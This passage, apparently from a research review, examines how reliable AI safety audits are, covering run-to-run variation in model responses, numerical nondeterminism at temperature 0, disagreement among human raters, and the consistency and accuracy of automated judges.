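*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) has the same problem. It tests SimpleAudit, a tool that scores a model's safety from 0 to 100, by comparing the average score from a few runs with the average from ten. For models with intact safeguards, the typical gap was 8.3 points after one run and 0.9 points after nine. If the runs are independent, the variance of the gap between k runs and the full ten is proportional to

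1/k − 1/10

This is 0.9 for one run and about 0.011 for nine, so the typical gap after nine runs should be one-ninth of the gap after one, or 0.9 points. That matches the reported figure exactly, but a much noisier tool would show the same one-ninth ratio. A nine-run average would typically differ by about 2.9 points from the average of a very long series of new runs. The paper relies on differences between models of 5 to 20 points, and the smallest of these are not far above this noise.

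Larsen suggests that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real risk for individual prompts, but less so for the overall refusal rate, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose the less common of two labels has an average probability of 10% across the 876 prompts. The variance within prompts is then at most 0.1, and the standard error from running each prompt only once is at most √(0.1/876), or 1.1 percentage points. Two auditors using the same prompts would report similar refusal rates but disagree about many individual prompts.

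### Up to a hundred runs per prompt

Keita Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the source of the coin-toss model in the previous section, used more runs per prompt than Larsen. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by risk category. In a first experiment, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1, so most of the failures were not due to a high temperature.

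These are averages over prompts, so they don't show how many prompts failed only some of the time. They also cover more than dangerous content, because a response counted as a failure if it was harmful, incoherent, or not a clear refusal. The last category could include harmless answers, some of which the SimpleSafetyTests raters would have labeled safe.

Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates the risk of failure. This is true of the share of prompts that have failed at least once, which can only grow with more runs, but not of the average failure rate, because extra runs make that estimate more precise without systematically raising it.

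The second experiment compared GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, as a stand-in for an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at the same temperature. On the three-run test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978, so they looked almost equally safe. Over 100 runs, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate was 7.8% and Gemma's was 19.5%.

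Something other than the number of runs must have differed between the two tests to produce this contrast, such as how the responses were labeled or scored. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe response, half a point for one that does not clearly refuse, and nothing for a harmful or incoherent one. By that rule, Gemma's labels in the 100-run test give a score of about 0.88, which is 0.10 below its three-run score on the same prompts. Three runs of 90 prompts make 270 responses, so the three-run score has a standard error of at most 0.017, too small to explain the gap.

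The definition of failure also changes how far apart the two models appear.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful responses, unclear refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS-20B under all three definitions, but an auditor could report from the same responses that it fails 2.5 times or 11 times as often, depending on the definition. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3%, while the rates for the other three models changed little.

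Broadwater found that estimated failure rates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 runs. Even after 50 runs, however, the estimate for a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Retrying a prompt that sometimes fails raises the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same response

Repeated runs at temperature 0 often produce different outputs, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change between runs.

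Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model does a vast number of additions for every token, and small differences can affect the final probabilities.

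Graphics processors speed up a long sum by splitting it into parts, and the best split depends on how many requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation between runs to this dependence rather than to parallel parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time, but the result changed when the batch size changed. Users of a shared server can't control the batch size. LMSYS gives the same explanation for variation in its own serving software.

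Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Processing the same text alone twice never changed the model's top choice of token. Processing it in a batch of 32 changed the top choice at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At each of those steps, the two leading tokens were almost tied, with probabilities in a ratio of about 51 to 49 or closer. Rounding would not change the first word in the earlier example, where "I" had a probability of 95% and "Sure" had 5%.

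At a rate of 0.19% per token, a 300-token response would have a 43% chance of at least one change if each token changed independently. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the response can diverge. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a set of school mathematics problems both alone and in a batch of 32, and found that 53.8% of responses differed somewhere between the two runs.

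The effect also occurs in much larger models. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

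Settings other than batch size also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that greedy decoding gave different results across them. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removed nearly all of the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found no changed tokens at 32 bits, but estimate that using 32 bits takes about twice the memory and computation.

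A quick test of repeatability can also mislead. In one experiment, a batch size of 32 had no effect on texts of 384 tokens, while batch sizes of 8 and 16 changed the calculation at more than half of the steps. An auditor who tested only the batch size of 32 would have concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable.

### How often rounding changes a safety label

Two responses can differ in wording and still both be refusals. Larsen compared the five responses to each prompt at temperature 0. All five matched character for character on 73.4% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet Qwen's safety label changed on only 81 of the 876 prompts, or about 9%.

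Some of those 81 flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and on nine of these the judge didn't give all five responses the same label. The same happened on one of the 643 prompts for which Llama's responses were identical. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. The judge could have caused more flips, because this check can't detect them when the responses differ.

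*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on harmful requests in plain and encoded form, found a similar pattern. Between repeated runs with greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, depending on the model, but the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Those changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching affects safety more than other behavior. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered safety prompts and ordinary test questions at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of the safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of the capability labels, which record whether an answer is correct.

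That difference largely disappeared when a reviewer read 63 cases in which the label had apparently changed and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. The rest came from errors in the automated scoring, which could, for example, change a label when the model had only reworded its refusal. The corrected rate, which depends on one reviewer's judgement, was about 0.16%. This is so close to the capability figure that the first test is weak evidence of a special risk to safety.

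A larger test with 15 models also found no general difference between safety and capability labels. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also had more safety label changes (correlation 0.91). An auditor could therefore first compare the text of a few repeated responses, which needs no judge, and use the result to decide how many repeats to run.

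The direction of the changes was inconsistent. In the 15-model test, 159 responses changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In a separate test of whether other users' requests in the same batch affect responses, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe responses. That test found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of 4.7 percentage points or more.

Kadadekar also confirmed the cause by rerunning 55 cases that had changed before. With standard software, 22 labels changed again, but none changed when batch-independent calculations were switched on.

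*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) ran 370 harmful prompts five times each at temperature 0 and found none whose response changed from safe to unsafe on a repeat. But when the prompts were reworded or translated, 5% to 13% of those that had received a safe response in their original form, depending on the model, received an unsafe one in at least one other form.

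| Source | Comparison at temperature 0 | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Five runs per prompt, three possible labels | 7.8% of prompts, on average |
| *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* | Repeats of the whole test | 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts |
| Kadadekar, three models | Different batch conditions | 0.51% before manual review, about 0.16% after |
| Kadadekar, 15 models | Different batch conditions | 0% to 2.39%, depending on the model |
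| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | Five runs of 370 prompts | No new unsafe responses |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different labels and numbers of runs. Still, they suggest that two runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 usually get the same label. An auditor who has a fixed budget and only wants to know how a model behaves at that setting is likely to learn more from rewording prompts than from repeating them. The case for repeated runs is much stronger at the higher temperatures that ordinary users often get.

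### Evidence on larger models

Little data has been published from repeated safety tests of the largest current models. Larsen tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and lists models with 70 billion or more as an open question. The Feynman experiment used a large model but a harmless prompt. Flip rates differ widely even among small models, so an auditor can't infer a large commercial model's rate from theirs.

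Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, ran one sensitive prompt repeatedly on more than 25 commercial model versions. The prompt asked the model to score, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics and migration. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in six of 20 runs at temperature 0 and gave a score in the other 14. In February 2026, it refused in three of 20. The 95% Wilson intervals for these refusal rates are 15% to 52% and 5% to 36%, so the two results don't show that the rate fell.

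Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were far more consistent, each giving the same score in all 20 runs in November, while Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning gave scores from 25 to 70. These results show that some large models vary at temperature 0, but they come from a single prompt about pseudoscience, so they don't show how often such models give dangerous answers.

A model can respond consistently through one access route and still respond differently through another. When Scarso and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 through its programming interface, it gave a score of 25 every time, but through the public website it refused in all 15 runs. More runs through either route alone would not have revealed the difference.

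## Studies of human raters who label the same responses

Repeated runs show how much a model's responses vary, but someone still has to judge which responses are unsafe. If two qualified raters would disagree, the result of an audit depends on which of them does the rating. Researchers measure this disagreement by having several raters label the same responses independently.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

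Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model responses to messages describing mental health problems. The researchers made up the messages, which covered risks such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis and eating disorders. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

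The psychiatrists met for 90 minutes to discuss the rating scales and practise scoring other examples. Each then scored all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each response. Two factors covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others covered qualities such as empathy, correctness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI system's role and recommends professional help.

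Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = response variance / (response variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance comes from some raters being stricter than others overall. Residual variance covers everything else, including a rater's reaction to one particular response and inconsistency. With all eight factors pooled, the ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so about 27% of the variance came from the responses and 73% from the raters and residual error. Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight factors fell below that threshold.

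Four factors had negative values of Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that also works with more than two raters and with ordered scales. Three were close enough to zero that they could be due to chance. The fourth, boundaries, was −0.203, which means the raters agreed less than chance would predict.

Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, they disagree on every response, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only about half the time, so alpha is about −1. Something similar happened with boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. The ICC for this factor was 0.087, so the raters' scores tended to rise and fall together, but very weakly.

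Raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. The figure was 0.60 both for responses that might reinforce hallucinations and for those that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for responses that might punish behavior related to ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But suicide ranked near the top of the ten categories and ADHD ranked last, so unless the researchers chose this pair in advance, chance could produce such a gap more easily than the p-value suggests.

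The ICC can also be low when the responses differ little in quality, just as kappa can be low when unsafe responses are rare. Expert C's harm scores averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little variation for the raters to agree on. The low ICCs for harm therefore don't show that the psychiatrists' scores were far apart on a typical response.

### What averaging more raters would achieve

If an auditor averages the scores of several raters, their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

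reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.269 and three raters, this gives 0.807 / 1.538, or about 0.52, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three psychiatrists. Reaching 0.8, which many researchers would accept for important decisions, would take 11 raters.

| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
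| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.41 | 18 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.37 | 21 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.22 | 42 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.52 | 11 |

The pooled figure is higher than the 0.21 average for the eight factors taken separately, probably because it also counts differences between factors, such as high harm scores and low boundaries scores, as agreement among raters. An auditor who cares specifically about harm would therefore need about 20 raters instead of 11.

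### Why averaging misleads when raters hold different principles

In interviews after the rating, the three psychiatrists described different ideas of a good response, although the formula assumes that raters are random draws from one population and that differences between them are error. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply might close the chat and not try again. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Expert A accepted a response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

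When A gave a response 4 for boundaries and C gave it 2, the average was 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still mildly over-directive, which was neither expert's opinion. More raters would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of them held each standard. The response would average 3.3 if seven of 11 raters shared A's standard and four shared C's, and 2.7 if the numbers were reversed. An auditor with a pass mark of 3 would pass the response in the first case and fail it in the second, although both panels consisted of qualified psychiatrists.

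Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical principles and that further discussion would not resolve it. Their evidence has some gaps. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own scores. The interviews took place after the rating, and Oesterling, Ren and colleagues warn in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision.

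One of the statistical arguments also conflicts with the rubric, in which a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's high harm scores therefore mean that C saw the least harm, but Jafari and colleagues interpret them as a sign that C saw the most, in line with C's strictness on other factors. Still, C was applying a different standard from A. Momentary inattention can't explain why C gave 92% of the responses the same score for boundaries.

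### Clinicians who agreed more closely

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement on a similar task. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases.

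These clinicians used a rubric with 30 specific items, which settled in advance some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, the rubric classifies failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. A rater with Expert C's views would still have to apply that rule.

Other features of the study probably raised agreement too. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and they received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The chatbots' behavior also varied widely, and the clinicians rated 31% of it as best practice and 24% as having high potential for harm. Even so, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between those two ratings, which accounted for 27.5% of such disagreements.

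Training and a detailed rubric don't always produce close agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, two calibration sessions helped ten clinicians apply the rubric, but they still found it difficult to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual chatbot replies were, and the single-rater ICC was 0.31, close to the psychiatrists' figure.

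As with SimpleSafetyTests, close agreement under one rubric doesn't mean that other experts would choose the same rules. An auditor should therefore split a broad question into observable ones. For example, Experts A and C would probably agree on whether a response contains the words "I am an AI". The auditor can then state openly whether leaving out those words counts as a failure.

### DICES and safety labels from large groups

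With three raters, it is hard to tell one person's unusual view from a widely shared one. The best-known attempt to collect safety labels from a large group is DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They argued that AI safety work had neglected differences between groups of people, and recruited demographically diverse raters to label conversations between people and a chatbot.

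The dataset has two parts. In the smaller one, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, producing 43,050 overall safety labels. The larger part has 990 conversations. According to *SimBench* (2025), which reuses it to test how well models simulate human answers, it had 173 raters from the United States and India and an average of 72 responses per question. The raters judged only the chatbot's last reply and could answer that it was unsafe, that it wasn't, or that they were unsure.

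Some of the replies are hard to label. In one conversation, a user says they are fine, and the chatbot responds, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater could find this considerate, rude or harmless.

DICES predates current models, so its disagreement rates don't apply to their responses. Its main value now is that every rater labeled every conversation in its smaller part, and the data show which rater gave each label. Few other datasets let researchers follow individual raters this way.

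### Dividing a budget between responses and raters

An auditor with a fixed number of labels to collect can get one label on each of many items or many labels on each of a few. Christopher Homan and Deepak Pandita of the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Flip Korn and Chris Welty of Google Research, have studied this choice in a series of papers. They write N for the number of items and K for the number of labels per item, so the total number of labels is N × K. They look for the split that makes it easiest to detect which of two models comes closer to human judgement.

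Real datasets are too small to test every split, so the researchers use simulated labels. The simulator that Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, describe works as follows:

1. For each item, it draws the probability that a person would choose each label, such as 70% safe, 10% unsure and 20% unsafe.
2. It draws K human labels from those probabilities.
3. It draws K labels for model A from the same probabilities, so that A imitates the human raters perfectly.
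4. It draws K labels for model B after mixing in random noise, with a weight of 30% in the main results.
5. It scores both models against the human labels, repeats the process 1,000 times, and compares the results with a simulation in which A and B do not differ.

Model B is constructed to be worse, so a good design should detect the difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Pandita and colleagues fitted the probabilities in the first step to five sets of real labels: the smaller part of DICES; toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments; the D3code collection, in which people in 21 countries rated 4,554 texts for offensiveness; and two sets of labels on tweets about jobs.

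The best split depended strongly on the scoring method. One score, accuracy, compares each model's most common label with the most common human label. Another, total variation, compares the whole spread of labels. The table shows the smallest budget in the experiment that detected the difference and the split that detected it most clearly.

| Dataset | Accuracy: items × labels per item | Total variation: items × labels per item |
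|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 × 1 | About 6 × 80 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 × 1 | About 8 × 120 |
| D3code | 1,250 × 2 | About 7 × 140 |

For example, suppose 90% of people would call a certain response safe, while model A labels it "safe" 90% of the time and model B 70% of the time. With 100 labels from each source, the most common label is "safe" for all three, so both models score perfectly on accuracy. With one label each, model A differs from the human label 18% of the time and model B 34% of the time, a gap that shows up clearly over many items. For total variation, 100 labels are much better than one, because they show that B's share of "safe" labels is about 20 points too low.

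In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise practitioners that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They add that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the split between items and raters per item suits the measure. The advice to use more raters applies to auditors who want to know how opinion divides on each item. For accuracy, Korn and Welty recommend more items instead.

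The recommended number of ratings also depends on how different the two models are. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used numerical ratings and smaller differences between the models. Even with 1,000 items, detecting a difference in average error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. When the measure only counted which model was closer to the human average on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters, because small changes in the scores rarely change which model is closer.

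The designs in the table don't transfer directly to safety audits. Six conversations might be enough to detect a model like the simulator's model B, whose labels are noisy on every topic, but they would be almost useless for finding a model that fails on only a few topics. In the simulator, K is both the number of human raters and the number of labels from each model, so the results don't isolate the benefit of adding raters.

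The simulated labels may also be unrealistic. Pandita and colleagues checked the fit by comparing how often each label occurs overall, which does not test whether the simulated items differ from one another as much as the real ones do. In one of the two sets of job tweets, under the fitted values, every tweet has nearly the same chance of getting the most common label, about 71%. Real tweets surely differ more than that. The researchers also have not tested their recommended splits by collecting new labels, because it would cost too much.

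### Following the same raters across items

Both simulators treat every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, one rater usually labels many responses, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. If the same K raters label all N responses, the error variance of the average score is

response variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

Labeling more responses does not reduce the middle term. Suppose raters' individual flag rates typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points. If one rater labels 1,000 responses, the result has a standard error of at least 5 points. If ten raters label 100 responses each, this part of the error falls to about 1.6 points. An auditor who wants only an average rate can therefore reduce the error a lot by dividing the work among more people, even if each response still gets just one label.

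In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by drawing repeated samples from real labels instead of inventing label probabilities. In one version of the DICES experiment, they drew a set of raters and used the same raters for every conversation. In another, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between labels from the same person.

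Keeping the raters together made differences between models harder to detect. With a budget of 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For the average difference between the spreads of labels, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, and it could be higher because 100 was the largest number tested. In the toxicity data, where the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments, taking the batches into account raised the budget for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500.

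The DICES results also weaken the earlier finding that accuracy needs only one label per item. With real labels, the best design for accuracy used 40 raters on each of 125 conversations. When the researchers made the two models more alike by using 20% noise instead of 30%, even 50,000 labels were not enough to detect a difference in accuracy if they kept the raters together.

### Disagreement as error and as information

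How much adding raters helps depends on why raters make mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the traditional view that every item has one true label. A rater can miss it because the item is difficult, because the rater has a stable tendency such as strictness or lack of expertise, or because of something temporary such as tiredness. On this view, averaging across raters reduces errors from individual tendencies and temporary lapses, but it doesn't help when a difficult item leads every rater to make the same mistake, so raters can agree completely and still be wrong.

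Chew and colleagues describe a second view, in which the true label can differ between raters. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) sets out a strong version, in which each label is a valid judgement and the spread of labels reflects real differences of opinion in the population. On that view, using the majority label discards information that the auditor may need.

Some disagreement between raters is plainly error. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to explain their answers. Later, the same people reviewed the explanations and could reject their own labels. Removing the labels that people rejected as their own mistakes raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, and reviews by the other annotators raised it to 0.69. The first increase is the better evidence of error, because removing labels that other people reject raises agreement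 even if those labels were reasonable. The task did not involve safety, so the share of errors in safety labels could be quite different.

Oesterling and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in DICES. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They compared the model's rules with those learned from safety experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They marked conversations as unsafe because the user was abusive, even though the chatbot had answered safely.

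Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The safety experts had labeled such replies safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them. Millennial raters tended to call a reply unsafe when the chatbot responded kindly to a user who believed the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age caused this difference.

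Majority voting doesn't distinguish random error from disagreement about standards. If ten raters label 100 responses and three of them flag each response as unsafe, a majority vote gives a failure rate of zero. Random error is a plausible explanation if a different three raters flag each response, but if the same three flag all 100, they are applying a different standard, and the majority label hides that nearly a third of the panel rejected every response. An auditor can tell these patterns apart only by recording who gave each label.

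A rater who consistently disagrees with others may hold a different standard or may have misunderstood the instructions. The auditor can test this by clarifying the instructions and asking the same people to rate the responses again. If the disagreement disappears, the instructions were probably the cause. If it remains and the raters repeat their earlier labels, they probably hold different standards. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, then reporting scores separately for each approach. They also suggest sending the responses that divide experts most for further human review.

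### What one rater's label can support

If disagreement between raters is mostly error, one rater's label is an imperfect measurement of the right answer. A failure label that a second person has confirmed is enough to show that a model can fail, but one rater's data cannot show how much that rater's strictness has shifted the failure rate.

If the standard itself is contested, the same label can still accurately report one person's view. It then shows that the model can fail by that person's standard, and the failure rate applies only to that standard. With a pass mark of 3 on the psychiatrists' boundaries scores, an audit by Expert A alone would have passed practically every response, while an audit by Expert C alone would have failed at least 92% of them, even though each would have accurately reported a qualified psychiatrist's view.

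If the same person rates two models, a constant tendency to be strict lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. But raters may be stricter about one model's style than another's. The psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's responses than in those of any other model, with an average distance of 0.92 points, compared with 0.65 for Llama 3.2. A single rater's scores can also fail to distinguish the models, as happened with Expert C, who gave nearly every response the same score.

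When a single rater flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the model does not fail. The rater may have missed some failures, or may have read every response carefully and accepted some that another expert would call dangerous. Having the same rater read more responses cannot rule out either possibility.

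## Studies of automated judges

Having people read every response is slow and expensive, so many auditors use an automated judge. Some use a classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Others give a general chat model a written rubric and ask it to grade each response. A judge can label thousands of responses without the fatigue that affects human readers, but an auditor who relies on one judge still has only one observer.

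### Whether a judge repeats its own verdict

A judge is itself a language model, so its verdict on the same response can change from one run to the next. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this with aisev, an open-source harness from the Japan AI Safety Institute. The harness uses a judge to pass or fail each response but doesn't set the judge's temperature or seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1. On borderline items, up to about 50% of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs, which is what random pass/fail labels would produce.

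Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Even when the judge could choose only its most probable token, its label still changed on one or two of seven borderline items. These items were unusually hard to label, so the result is not a flip rate for ordinary responses. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so auditors can't use this partial remedy on them.

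Borderline items are most exposed to the rounding differences described earlier, because the judge gives "pass" and "fail" nearly equal probabilities. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that some judges changed their vote between repeated runs at temperature 0 when choosing the safer of two responses. They point out that a changed vote may simply mean that the judge rates the two responses about equally safe, and they advise averaging the results of repeated runs.

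Averaging a judge's repeated scores works well when the responses differ clearly. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested a judge that scores sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the correlation between the average score and the true level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. However, the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels, and averaging five scores removed more than half of the noise.

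In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured how consistently 16 judges repeated their verdicts at temperature 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder test of whether judges can recognize correct answers. They also cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

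A consistent judge can still be badly biased. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency score of any judge, 0.992, but its choices were 19 percentage points from an even split. Repeating the same comparisons in the same order would not reveal this bias.

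An auditor can also mistake saved answers for consistency. Anand (2026) first asked judges to score the same responses repeatedly in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, and 99.8% of the repeats were identical. The software that passed requests to the judges had stored the first answer and was returning copies. Anand discovered this only because the harness had recorded an identifier for each answer.

How much a judge's inconsistency matters depends on how the auditor uses the verdicts. Suppose a judge labels 20 of 1,000 responses pass or fail at random, with equal probability, and labels the rest the same way every time. The reported failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer releases a model only when it passes every item, three randomly labeled items reduce its chance of passing to one in eight, even if it passes all the others.

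### How well judges match human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people had labeled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge was a classifier built for HarmBench, the benchmark the responses came from. The other three were small open chat models given a short rubric.

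Precision is the share of flagged responses that people called harmful. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. Together, the judges' precision, recall and accuracy imply that people called about 45% of the responses harmful. They also give the share of responses that each judge would have reported as harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged as harmful |
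|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

An auditor could have reported a failure rate of 3% or 53% from the same responses, depending on the judge. The weakest judge, Qwen2.5-3B, agreed with people on 57% of the responses, barely more than the 55% it would have scored by labeling every response safe.

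Low recall especially weakens a result with no flagged failures. If the judge catches only 5.9% of failures, zero flags in 100 responses puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 50% instead of 3%.

These figures don't show that chat models in general make poor judges. Gao tested small models, compressed them to run on a single graphics card, and did not tune the rubric. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench created this dataset to validate that classifier.

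The same classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues. They ran 100 HarmBench requests on four open models, both directly and with several jailbreaks, and collected 6,642 human labels for the responses. They then compared four judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

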